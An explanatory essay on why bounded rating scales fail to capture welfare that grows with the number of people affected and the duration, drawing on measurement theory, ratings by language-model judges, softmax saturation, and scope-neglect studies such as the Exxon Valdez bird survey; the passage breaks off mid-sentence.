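# Bounded rating scales and the adding up of welfare across people and time

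## What adding up welfare asks of a measurement

A bounded scale has a lowest and a highest permitted answer, such as 1 and 10. Psychologists and economists use such scales to record how happy people are or how much pain they feel, and other researchers use them to ask people or language models how good or bad a whole outcome is. Outcomes differ in extent (how many people or other welfare subjects they affect) and duration (how long they last for those subjects). Extent and duration have no fixed limit, but the ratings do, which causes problems when someone treats the ratings as amounts of welfare and adds them up.

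Suppose a rater scores bad outcomes from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and gives "1,000 people in pain for a day" an 8. The rater then scores 10,000 people in the same pain for a day, and the original 1,000 people in that pain for ten days. Only 9 and 10 remain for worse outcomes, and the rater gives both new outcomes a 9. The rater may think each is ten times as bad as the first, but the scale stops at 10, so the scores can't show that. Someone who sees only the scores might conclude that the extra 9,000 people or nine days hardly matter to the rater.

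### The additive rule

Whether 9 is too low depends on how much worse the new outcomes are. One answer comes from the additive rule, on which the total welfare effect of an outcome is the sum, over all the people it touches, of the intensity of the effect on each person multiplied by its duration:

W = Σᵢ (sᵢ × dᵢ)

Here sᵢ is how intense the effect is for person i and dᵢ is how long it lasts. When n people all suffer with the same intensity s for the same time d, the sum reduces to W = n × s × d. With time measured in days, the first outcome in the example comes to 1,000 × s and the other two both come to 10,000 × s, so they are equally bad and each is ten times as bad as the first. Pain for 10,000 people over ten days would be a hundred times as bad as the first. Doubling extent or duration, with all else fixed, doubles the measured welfare effect. This property is called linear scaling,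 and a score that stops at 10 cannot maintain it indefinitely.

Bentham (1789) gave an early version of the rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which lists seven circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or pain to a group, including intensity, duration and extent. His procedure is to add up one person's pleasures and pains separately, do the same for everyone else concerned, and then weigh total pleasure against total pain. He expected people to keep this procedure in mind, not to carry it out before every moral judgment.

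Ninety years later the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, turned the procedure into an integral over the number of people, the time and the degree of pleasure. He proposed as a practical principle that the same pleasure counts n times as much if n times as many people enjoy it, or if it lasts n times as long. He admitted that it was open to question whether one pleasure can be n times as intense as another, and he resorted to counting just-perceivable increments, the smallest rises in pleasure that a person can notice. If one pleasure is n times as many increments above zero as another, it is worth as much as the lesser pleasure enjoyed by n times as many people or for n times as long. Intensity has no ready-made unit like people or days, so somebody has to construct one.

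Many philosophers reject the additive rule, but it is a good yardstick because it gives a precise prediction against which anyone can check a set of ratings, namely that ten times as many people means ten times the effect. Even closely related views differ from it in places. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, count a view as additive if it applies some function to each person's lifetime welfare and sums the results. Total utilitarianism sums welfare without adjusting it. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, uses a concave function, so each further loss to the same person counts for more than the last. Prioritarians can therefore agree that ten times as many equally placed sufferers make an outcome ten times as bad, but on their view ten days of pain for one person are more than ten times as bad as one day. This departs from linear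 scaling in the opposite direction from a flat rating.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A rating supports a claim such as "ten times worse" only if it comes from the right kind of scale. The standard classification, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), sorts scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing the information they record. S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, wrote the paper after a committee of the British Association had failed, over seven years, to agree on whether human sensation could be measured.

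On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, only the order counts, so any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid. This makes sums unreliable. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives the example of self-reported health, which statisticians often code from 5 for "excellent" down to 1 for "poor". Because only the order of the grades has meaning, 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 would be equally valid. Under the usual coding, a pair of people with one in excellent health and one in poor health averages 3, the same as a pair who are both in good health (the middle grade). Under the other coding, the first pair averages 5.5 and the second still averages 3.

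On an interval scale, the differences between values are meaningful as well as their order. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, the point at which there is none of the thing being measured. A plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches, because changing the unit only multiplies every value by a constant. Stevens put counts of objects and periods of time on ratio scales, though he classed calendar dates as interval. Extent and duration therefore pose no difficulty. Intensity is doubtful because of the nature of the attribute itself, not just the choice of numbers. Michell (1997) holds that an attribute is measurable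 because its magnitudes stand in ratios to one another. On this view, if pains do not stand in such ratios, no questionnaire can measure their intensity.

The score for an outcome ten times as bad as the rater's 8 depends on which number means "no harm at all". If that number is 0, just below the printed scale, the score is 80. If it is 1, the 8 is seven steps up and the score is 71. Some scales run from very good to very bad with a neutral point at 5. On those, the 8 is three steps from neutral and the score is 35. All three scores are off the scale, and no one can tell which is right until someone specifies the zero point.

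Adding up effects requires a little less of a measurement than adding up whole lives. Morreau and Weymark note that the utilitarian sum requires comparisons of people's gains and losses, while a rule based only on the worst-off person's welfare requires comparisons of levels. A gain or loss is a difference between two levels, and its natural zero is no change. Where zero falls on the scale of people's welfare doesn't matter so long as the same people exist either way, but it does once the number of people who ever live can vary. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that the total view is then well defined only relative to a zero point, which philosophers usually place where a life becomes worth living.

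In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticize later users of Stevens's typology, including designers of statistical software, for not dealing with objections as old as the typology. Stevens himself allowed that averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results. But whichever statistics an analyst may compute, calling one amount "ten times" another still has no meaning without a zero to count from.

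### Latent value and response function

An evaluator rates an outcome in two steps. They first form a latent value, which is their underlying valuation of the outcome, and then convert it into a reported number using a response function. In happiness surveys, circumstances first lead to a feeling, which the respondent then reports. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, calls the rule for the second step the reporting function and compares several shapes it could take.

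Each point on a linear scale stands for the same amount of feeling, while each point on a logarithmic scale, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, might stand for a tenfold increase. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed an arc-tangent function, which is steep in the middle and flattens towards both ends, so that large changes in feeling near the ends barely change the rating. This effect is called saturation. Ng's reason was that happiness has no logical maximum. If a linear scale had to cover the whole logical range, losing one's job might register as a fall too small to interpret. Plant replies that respondents who want to be understood would not choose a curve that listeners have no way of guessing. They would use a linear scale with its ends at the realistic limits of feeling. He grants that if the ends fall short of those limits, someone who answers 10 today cannot report being happier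 tomorrow.

The answers 8, 9 and 9 could come from either of two raters, and the ratings alone don't show which. One rater values the outcomes as the additive rule requires but reports on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold increase adds one point. The other reports on a linear scale but thinks the larger outcomes are only slightly worse.

Plant makes a similar point about the Weber–Fechner law, under which a stimulus such as light or sound must roughly double to produce each further step of sensation. The law relates stimulus to experience, so researchers who infer it from people's reports have already assumed that reports are linear in experience. Similarly, a curve of ratings plotted against the number of people reflects both valuation and reporting, so attributing its flatness to one requires an assumption about the other.

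The response function may also shift from one item to the next. Morreau and Weymark describe two people whose welfare levels are 40 and 70. Both levels fall by half, to 20 and 35, but the unit of measurement also halves, so the figures return to 40 and 70 and don't show the loss. Something similar happens when a rater reaches the 10,000-person item and decides that a 10 must now stand for something worse.

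### Whole outcomes and single moments

The rater in the example gives a whole-outcome rating, a single number that must reflect intensity, duration and extent together. A momentary rating covers only one person's state at one moment, as when someone reports their current pain as 6 out of 10.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument whose index continually registers the height of one person's pleasure and traces it as a curve. The quantity of happiness between two times is the area between that curve and the zero line. This is temporal integration, and the index doesn't have to represent duration because the width of the area already does. One could then add the areas for different people. However, Edgeworth set no upper limit on the index and wrote of it springing up towards infinity.

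Plant defends bounded scales by comparing them to a kettle that reads up to 100 degrees, which is all one needs for water. He finds it plausible that shared biology gives people everywhere much the same highs and lows. This is a reason to expect realistic endpoints for what one person feels, but biology doesn't limit how many people an outcome affects or how long it lasts, so the argument does not carry over to ratings of whole outcomes.

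### Three sources of a flat rating

When a rating hardly rises with extent or duration, the cause may be the format, neglect by the evaluator, or a considered view that further people or hours matter less. The format is the cause when the latent value grows as it should but the scale or the response function compresses that growth in the report. Neglect affects the latent value itself, because the evaluator pictures someone in pain without taking in the number of people or days. Psychologists call it scope insensitivity when a valuation rises too little, or not at all, with extent, and duration neglect when the length of an episode has little effect on its valuation.

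A rater may understand the numbers and still deny, after reflection, that they add up. In *Aggregation within lives*, Temkin (2009) argues that principles opposed to simple addition sometimes apply within a single life as well as across lives. A rater could therefore deny that ten days of pain are just ten times as bad as one day. If that is the rater's view, a flat rating reports it accurately and needs no correction.

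Some departures from addition still don't justify a flat rating. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) describes the many ethicists who would save one person's life rather than any number of people's fingers, but would let enough lost arms outweigh a life. On this view, called limited aggregation, we should minimise aggregate harm only where the harms are close enough in size. The 1,000 and the 10,000 suffer identical pains, so their numbers should count in full. Limited aggregation would put a ceiling on the ratings only if the same scale also had to cover much graver harms, such as deaths.

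Variable value views apply a flattening curve to the number of people who ever live, not to the number in pain. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea that population increases have more value when there are few people than when there are many. In the version Greaves sets out, the value of a state of affairs is average well-being multiplied by a function of population size that levels off towards a limit, much as a saturating scale does. When 10,000 existing people are in pain instead of 1,000, population size stays the same and only the average changes, so the loss still grows in proportion to the number in pain.

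Even for added people, the flattening may matter little in practice. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) fitted two leading views of this kind to plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time, together with a very weak principle about adding people. Both views came out nearly the same as the total view. Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result, that average and variable value views converge on an additive one when a choice leaves a large enough background population unaffected. A rater who wants to defend 8, 9 and 9 on principle therefore needs a more direct claim, such as that the ten-thousandth person's pain adds less badness than the first person's.

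People who agree that a rating is flat can still disagree about the remedy. Some think evaluators neglect number and duration on any scale, so a new format would change little. Others would use the bounded scale only for momentary intensity, then multiply by the number of people and the duration. Still others would replace direct ratings with utilities inferred from many choices between outcomes.

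## Why a bounded score cannot grow in proportion to people or time

A rater who accepts the additive rule and wants to report by it must raise the score by the same amount for each additional person in pain. On a bounded scale, this becomes impossible once enough people are involved, however carefully the rater thinks about the numbers. This limit is the best reason to blame the scale for flat ratings, because it follows from arithmetic and requires no assumption about psychology.

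### The proof

Let the scale run from a lowest answer L to a highest answer M. An outcome that affects nobody scores L, and each person affected adds a fixed amount k, which is greater than zero. The score for n people is then

score(n) = L + k × n

The score can't exceed M, so k × n can't exceed M − L, and n can't exceed (M − L)/k. At that number of people the score equals M, and one more person would require a score of M + k, which is not on the scale. A smaller k raises this limit but doesn't remove it, since (M − L)/k is finite for every k above zero. On a scale from 1 to 10, a rater who adds a thousandth of a point per person reaches 10 at 9,000 people, and one who adds a millionth reaches it at 9 million. The same proof applies to duration, with days in place of people.

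Repeatedly doubling the number of people quickly uses up the scale. Suppose 1,000 people in pain score 2, which is one point above the bottom. Linear scaling then requires a 3 for 2,000 people, a 5 for 4,000 and a 9 for 8,000. A fourth doubling, to 16,000 people, requires a 17, which is above the top of the scale.

If a rater raises the score for every extra person, but not by equal steps, the steps must shrink towards zero because they can add up to no more than M − L. On the 1-to-10 scale, at most nine people can each add a full point, and at most 900 can each add a hundredth of a point or more.

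One formula with this property is 1 + 9n/(n + 1,000). It gives 5.5 for 1,000 people, 9.18 for 10,000, 9.91 for 100,000 and 9.99 for a million. The score still rises with the number of people, but the last 900,000 add only 0.08 of a point. If the rater must answer in whole numbers, the last two outcomes both get a 10.

Ng (2008), in *Happiness Studies*, described the same difficulty for one person's happiness. He imagined a man who rates himself 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. Five years later the man is a third less happy, so he correctly answers 7. After another five years he is ten times as happy as he was at the start. A linear answer would now be 35, which is 30 points above neutral instead of 3, but he answers 9 because he expects to become happier still and wants to leave room. On these figures the step from 8 to 9 covers 27 times as much happiness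 as the step from 7 to 8, though Ng puts it at ten times. Ng added that the case described his own life fairly accurately.

Readers may doubt that anyone's happiness rises tenfold, but tenfold differences in the number of people affected are common. One earthquake can easily injure ten or a hundred times as many people as another.

Ng also looked for compression in published ratings of daily activities on a scale from 0 to 6. Sex averaged 5.1, relaxing 4.42 and commuting 3.45, so the gap between sex and relaxing was smaller than the gap between relaxing and commuting. Ng thought the first gap must really be the larger one, and inferred that people squeeze their answers together near the top of the scale. This is weak evidence because it relies on his view of how much better sex is than relaxing, which he supported with an evolutionary argument rather than a separate measurement.

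### Range against resolution

A rater can keep equal steps by deciding in advance on the largest number of people the scale must cover, but this reduces resolution, the ability to show small differences. Suppose someone rates outcomes in whole numbers from 1 to 10 and wants the ratings to rise linearly from 0 to 1,000,000 people. The scale has nine steps, so each step covers about 111,000 people. After rounding, any outcome that affects fewer than about 55,500 people gets a 1, so one person in pain and 50,000 people in pain get the same score.

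The rater could narrow the range to 1,000 people, so that each point covers about 111 people, but then 50,000 people and a million people both get a 10. In general, a scale with S steps that covers R people has R/S people per step, so improving resolution without narrowing the range requires more steps. For a range of a million people, a 0–100 scale would have 10,000 people per point, and a 0–1,000 scale would have 1,000. To register every person up to a million, the scale would need a million steps, and the rating would then be a count.

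The same problem arises with duration. If the scale has to cover pain lasting up to 80 years, each of its nine steps stands for almost nine years, so a day of pain and four years of pain both get a 1. A rating of a whole outcome has to cover both people and time, so the two ranges multiply. A million people for 80 years comes to about 29 billion person-days, or 3.2 billion per point. On that scale, a million people in pain for four years would get the same 1 as one person in pain for a day.

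On the very wide linear scale that Ng considered, few people could use decimals precisely enough for them to help. An ordinary change of 20 per cent would be something like the difference between 5.0010 and 5.0012, so raters would have to report their happiness to four decimal places.

Many raters use only some of the whole numbers on a scale. *The econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2024) describes survey respondents who simplify a scale by considering only some of its answers, such as the lowest, middle and highest. For respondents who use only those three, a 0–10 scale has two steps, from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10. If the scale had to cover a million people linearly, each step would stand for half a million people.

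Language models also sometimes use only a few of the scores available to them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports how models graded essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so it lost detail when it turned its assessment into a number.

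Adding points to a scale improves its resolution, but by less than the number of points suggests. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve models separately rate the better and the worse of two answers to the same prompt. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave both answers the same score in about 43 per cent of pairs on a 1–5 scale and 27 per cent on a 1–10 scale.

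Finer scales can also reduce agreement between raters. In a small check for *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how language models use stored memories, three models scored 30 samples and agreed exactly on 40 per cent of them with a 5-point scale but only 13 per cent with a 10-point scale. Some of that drop is inevitable, because ten answers leave more room for disagreement than five. But *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also compared models with human graders on six benchmarks and found that they agreed most closely on a 0–5 scale and least closely on a 0–10 scale.

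### Answers at the top of the scale

If two outcomes both receive a 10, we can't tell from the ratings which is better. Ratings often cluster near the top of the scale. When Girrbach and colleagues used a 1–10 scale, the better answers often scored above 8, and some models gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8.

Statisticians can partly correct for answers crowding at the end of a scale by treating those answers as censored, meaning that the true value lies at that end or beyond it. A Tobit model then estimates how the underlying values vary, assuming they follow a particular distribution. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on attitudes, used this method to check whether the top of a 1–5 scale had hidden an effect. About 27 per cent of participants gave the highest answer when asked whether science benefits people like them. The estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations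 with or without the correction, so the crowding at the top had not hidden an effect in this case.

A correction of this kind gives estimates for groups, but it can't show which of two people who both answered 5 held the stronger view. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows the same limit with simulated exams. When the exam was so easy that a quarter of the examinees answered every question correctly, a model with a bounded scale of ability and a model with an unbounded one were equally poor at telling the best examinees apart.

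The paper attributes this ceiling effect to the exam results, which no longer contain anything that could separate the top examinees, and not to the scale on which an analyst later places people's ability. A response format that stops at 10 also loses this information before the analysis, when the rater answers, so the result supports those who blame the format. It also means that they can't repair old ratings by choosing an unbounded model afterwards.

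### Choice probabilities

Researchers who study language models often record choices between two outcomes instead of ratings. The resulting choice probabilities also have a maximum of 1.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, which has no upper or lower limit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

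Here uᵢ is the logit of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the probability is spread. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of human choice, in which each option has a utility plus some random noise. The logits take the place of the utilities.

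Softmax probabilities are shares of a fixed total, so each option's share depends on the other options' utilities as well as its own. With τ = 1, an option with a utility of 2 gets a share of 0.881 against an option with a utility of 0. Adding a third option with a utility of 2 lowers the first option's share to 0.468, although its own utility hasn't changed. A share therefore doesn't measure how good or bad an outcome is.

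The formula keeps the ratio between the first two options the same, at about 7.4 to 1. But in experiments with investment choices, Buchanan and Foster found that adding a plainly worse asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original assets over another, because the addition changed the logits themselves.

With only two options and τ = 1, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference in utility:

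P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

The same formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is the usual basis for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that its scores are unbounded and that the probability depends only on the difference between them.

Suppose an evaluator follows the additive rule exactly and gives relief from pain a utility of 0.1 per person. It chooses between relieving some number of people and doing nothing, which has a utility of zero. The last column of the table below shows the chance that it chooses relief every time when a researcher asks the question 20 times.

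| People relieved | Utility | Probability of choosing relief | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.881 | 8% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.982 | 70% |
| 80 | 8 | 0.9997 | 99% |

The utility doubles in each row, but the last doubling raises the probability by less than 0.02. Twenty samples per pair are usually too few to distinguish 40 people from 80. In about seven experiments out of ten, both pairs would produce 20 choices out of 20. Even if the 40-person pair produced 19, chance could explain the difference.

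More samples help only up to a point, because the number a researcher needs grows exponentially with the number of people. On average, the evaluator chooses to do nothing once in 56 samples when 40 people would get relief and once in about 3,000 when 80 would. For 160 people, it would do so once in about 9 million.

The utilities can still be recovered from the exact probabilities by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 4 for the 40-person pair and 8 for the 80-person pair. Researchers use this when they fit utilities to choices, but a probability so close to 1 is hard to estimate.

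An evaluator with linear utilities would produce choice probabilities that level off only near 0 or 1. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often models would sacrifice some people to save others as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose from 1:10 to 10:1. Most models followed an S-shaped curve when they read the dilemmas as text. For one of them, LLaMA-3.2-90B, the probability rose from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The upper limit of 1 can't explain why it didn't go higher.

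### Saturating outputs and training

Some neural networks produce a score with a final layer that squeezes any input into a fixed interval. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), is the same logistic curve as before and runs from 0 to 1. The tanh function has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1, with σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that the sigmoid is nearly linear around zero and heavily compresses the size of its input elsewhere.

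If a network represented badness internally as 0.1 per person and passed the total through a sigmoid, its output would be 0.982 for 40 people and 0.9997 for 80. Dividing the total by a large number first would keep it in the nearly linear part of the curve. But small numbers of people would then barely change the output, so the network has the same tradeoff between range and resolution as a human rater.

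Saturation also makes such a network hard to train. Training changes a network's weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a small change in each weight. If the error is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, the gradient has the slope of the sigmoid, σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), as a factor. That slope is 0.25 when z is 0, about 0.018 when z is 4 and about 0.0003 when z is 8. For an equally large error, the correction is roughly 750 times smaller when z is 8 than when z is 0.

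The slope of tanh also falls almost to zero away from the centre. According to the review *Machine learning in solar physics* (2023), this problem held back neural network research for years. It is worse in networks with many saturating layers, because the small slopes multiply. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that practitioners mostly switched to ReLU, a function with no upper limit.

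A different measure of error can remove part of the problem. In Bradley–Terry training, the size of each correction depends on 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred option's score minus the other's. When the model scores the wrong option much higher, this factor is close to 1 and the correction is large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the correction shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the right answer, which focuses training on the difficult pairs.

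This is useful for learning which option is better, but less useful for learning how much better. Suppose the training data compare relief for 40 people with doing nothing, and relief for 80 people with doing nothing. In both cases the label records only that relief is better. Once the model has a gap of 4 for each pair, the factor is 0.018, and training does little to widen the 80-person gap to 8. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) similarly criticizes standard Bradley–Terry training for treating all pairs alike, however far apart the options are. Direct comparisons of 80 people with 70 would give a stronger signal, because those options are close in value.

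### Logarithmic ratings

A rater can fit a very wide range onto a few points if each point stands for a multiplication. With base 10, the rule is

rating = 1 + log₁₀(n)

If each extra point means ten times as many people, one person gets a 1, ten people get a 2, a million get a 7 and a billion get a 10. The proof still applies, since ten billion people would need an 11, but the limit is now much higher. The rating isn't proportional to the number of people, but it doesn't need to be, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the number as 10 to the power of (rating − 1).

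Engineers use this kind of coding in practice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents Dreamer, a program that learns tasks from rewards that can differ enormously in size. Dreamer's network predicts a compressed version of each reward, using a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Dreamer uses symlog, which adds 1 to the size of a reward, takes the logarithm, and restores the reward's sign, so it also works for zero and negative rewards. A reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9 and a reward of 1,000,000 becomes 13.8. An exact inverse, symexp, turns the predictions back into rewards. Symlog has no upper limit, so growing rewards never reach a ceiling as they would on a 1-to-10 scale.

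Converting a logarithmic rating back into a number of people magnifies errors. With base 10, a rater who answers 8 instead of 7 has reported ten million people instead of one million. On the linear scale that covers a million people, a one-point error is always about 111,000 people. Rounding alone can cause large errors on the logarithmic scale, because a 7 could stand for anything from about 316,000 to 3.2 million people.

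Averaging scores can mislead too. If two raters answer 6 and 8, their average of 7 corresponds to a million people. But the 6 corresponds to 100,000 people and the 8 to ten million, which average just over five million.

Language models' ratings are often off by about a point. Girrbach and colleagues had each model rate the same answer ten times, and even the most consistent models gave their most frequent rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade identical answers on thirteen numerical ranges, such as 0–5, 0–1,000 and 0.74–1.48, and converted the scores to a common 0–100 scale. About 14 per cent of the scores differed by more than 10 points from the score for the same answer on the 0–5 range.

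Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, found that changing one feature of the scale moved five models' scores by an average of about a tenth of the scale's length. None of the models was using a logarithmic scale, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale from 1 to 10, the same shift would be 0.9 of a point, or nearly an eightfold error in the number of people.

Decoding a score also requires knowing which rule the rater used. Nine steps up the scale lead from one person to 512 if each step doubles the number, but to a billion if each step multiplies it by ten. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, raised this problem for studies of income. Researchers had claimed to show that each extra dollar adds less happiness than the last, but he argued that they first had to know whether reported happiness rises in proportion to actual happiness.

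### Finite ranges and latent values

The proof assumes that the number of people or days has no limit. Many practical questions have one, and a bounded scale can then be linear throughout. If a flood threatens a village of 900 people, each one-point increase on a 1-to-10 scale can represent 100 more people. The share of a population that an outcome affects never exceeds 100 per cent, so a 0–100 scale covers it. The world's living population is also finite, at about eight billion, but a linear 1-to-10 scale for it would need roughly 900 million people per point. For populations this large, the scale's coarse resolution is a more serious problem than its ceiling.

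Ratings can also be flat when the scale has ample room for them to vary. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked language models how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated each amount separately, they often gave even small amounts ratings close to the maximum. Two of the models also rated all the amounts together in one prompt, and their ratings then rose almost in a straight line on the same scale.

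The bound alone therefore can't explain the flat ratings in the first condition. A model given only one amount isn't told that the largest will be £12, so its rating may leave too little room on the scale for the other amounts.

A bounded output can also come from an unbounded latent value. A language model, for example, computes its probabilities, which can't exceed 1, from unbounded logits. Girrbach and colleagues looked for finer distinctions behind ratings that had bunched near the top of the scale. One of their methods averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model rating an answer gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.4, the weighted rating is 9.4. Another answer might get 9.1, though 9 is the most likely rating for both.

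Weighted ratings matched or beat ordinary ratings at predicting which of two answers people or GPT-4 preferred, with gains of up to five percentage points. They allow finer distinctions between answers, but they still can't go above 10. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate quality from a model's internal activity, which have no built-in upper limit. However, these probes measured the quality of written answers. Whether a model's internal valuation of suffering grows in proportion to the number of people would have to be tested separately.

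## The view that evaluators neglect number and duration on any scale

Removing the top of a scale would not help if the evaluator never took the number of people into account. On this view, a rating that stays flat as the number grows is accurate, because the evaluator's latent value stays flat too. Supporters rely mainly on studies in which people answered with sums of money, prison sentences or choices between experiences, none of which is capped at 10.

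### Paying to save birds

The best-known of these studies followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon expected a claim for damages based on contingent valuation, in which economists ask people how much they would pay for something with no market price. The company hired a team to examine the method, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported the results. Exxon stood to gain if the method proved unreliable, though Desvousges later wrote that he had expected it to pass and was surprised by the result.

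Visitors to two shopping malls near Atlanta read about ponds of waste oil in which migratory waterfowl land and die. A new regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and consumers would pay for the nets through higher prices. Each respondent read that the nets would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year.

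| Birds saved per year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The dollar scale has no upper limit, so respondents could have scaled their offers linearly with the number of birds, which would have raised the mean from $80 to $800 and then to $8,000. A household's income does limit what it can pay. Desvousges and colleagues also discarded any answer above a quarter of the respondent's income, so an offer of $8,000 would have counted only from someone who earned at least $32,000. But income can't explain why the median stayed at $25, because most people who would pay $25 for 2,000 birds could afford $30 or $50 for 20,000.

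The samples were too small to rule out a modest rise. Each version had about 285 usable answers, and the researchers calculated that the differences they saw would have been statistically significant with samples at least twice as large. One of their two statistical models put the mean at $81 for 2,000 birds and $123 for 200,000, an increase of only about 50% for a hundred times as many birds.

A more serious doubt is that respondents may not have been valuing the birds at all. When the team tested early drafts, many people estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Nets over the same ponds cost the same however many birds they save, so these people would have had good reason to give the same answer to all three versions. The team added a sentence in bold type to discourage this, but some respondents may have done it anyway.

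The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds on the migration route, depending on the version. A respondent who relied on these phrases would have seen much less difference between the versions than one who relied on the number of deaths.

A companion experiment on oil spills avoids some of these problems. One group considered local response centres that would prevent 90 per cent of the damage from spills under 50,000 gallons. Another considered the same centres plus regional ones that would prevent 75 per cent of the damage from larger spills. The second group did not offer to pay more than the first, although its programme would plainly cost more.

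The researchers asked this question in two formats. Some respondents named their own figure, and others said yes or no to a stated price. When asked directly, 34 per cent agreed to pay $1,000, but only 3 per cent named that much themselves. The amounts people would pay did not rise with the size of the programme in either format, which is what we would expect if the neglect came from the evaluators rather than the scale.

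### An attitude to a typical case

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, attribute such results to how respondents form their answers. Respondents picture a typical case, such as an exhausted bird whose feathers are soaked in oil, and convert the strength of the feeling it provokes into whatever units the answer requires. The number of birds doesn't appear in an image of one bird, so it barely affects the feeling or the answer.

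If this view is right, ratings and payments are two ways of expressing the same attitude, and removing the top of the scale changes only the units. Kahneman and colleagues found that average payments ranked a range of public causes in much the same order as average ratings did. They also cite a survey in which residents of four western states offered only 28 per cent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

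The bird survey partly supports this explanation. In the researchers' main statistical model, people who agreed that any death of migratory waterfowl is a serious problem would pay $39 to $62 more than others, depending on the version. People who had hunted waterfowl would pay $42 to $112 more. The mean payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds differed by only $8, so how people felt about waterfowl mattered more than how many would die. However, the model accounted for only a small part of the variation in payments.

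If a response depends on a mental image of a victim, a larger number of victims could even weaken the response by making each one harder to picture. Nordgren and McDonnell (2011), in *The Scope-Severity Paradox*, had participants read about a fraud with either three victims or 30. Those who read about 30 judged the crime less severe and recommended a lighter punishment. The researchers also found that, in real jury verdicts, defendants who had harmed more people tended to receive lighter penalties. The verdicts are weaker evidence than the experiment because court cases differ in many ways besides the number of victims.

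A ceiling on the scale can give a crime with 30 victims the same score as a crime with three, but it can't easily explain a lower score. The response function could still have shifted between the groups, because each participant read only one version. Someone who reads about three victims may compare the crime with petty theft, while someone who reads about 30 may think of famous frauds that ruined thousands. The recommended punishments make such a shift less likely, because a year in prison is the same length for both groups, but they don't rule it out.

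### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

People may judge a long experience by a few of its moments, much as they judge a group by one of its members. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths. The viewers reported their feelings continuously during each clip and rated the whole clip afterwards. Length had only a small effect on the overall ratings, and changes in the viewers' feelings during the clips accounted for all of that effect. The overall ratings looked like a weighted average of the viewers' feelings at a few moments.

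In a second experiment, 96 people ranked the same clips by how much each had added to the overall pleasantness or unpleasantness of the session. Each clip takes its own place in a ranking, so clips cannot bunch together at a top score, and a viewer who thought a longer clip was worse could always rank it as worse. Length again had little effect, and it had the least effect when people ranked the clips from memory.

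Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) dispensed with ratings and rankings in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Thirty-two men each went through two trials:

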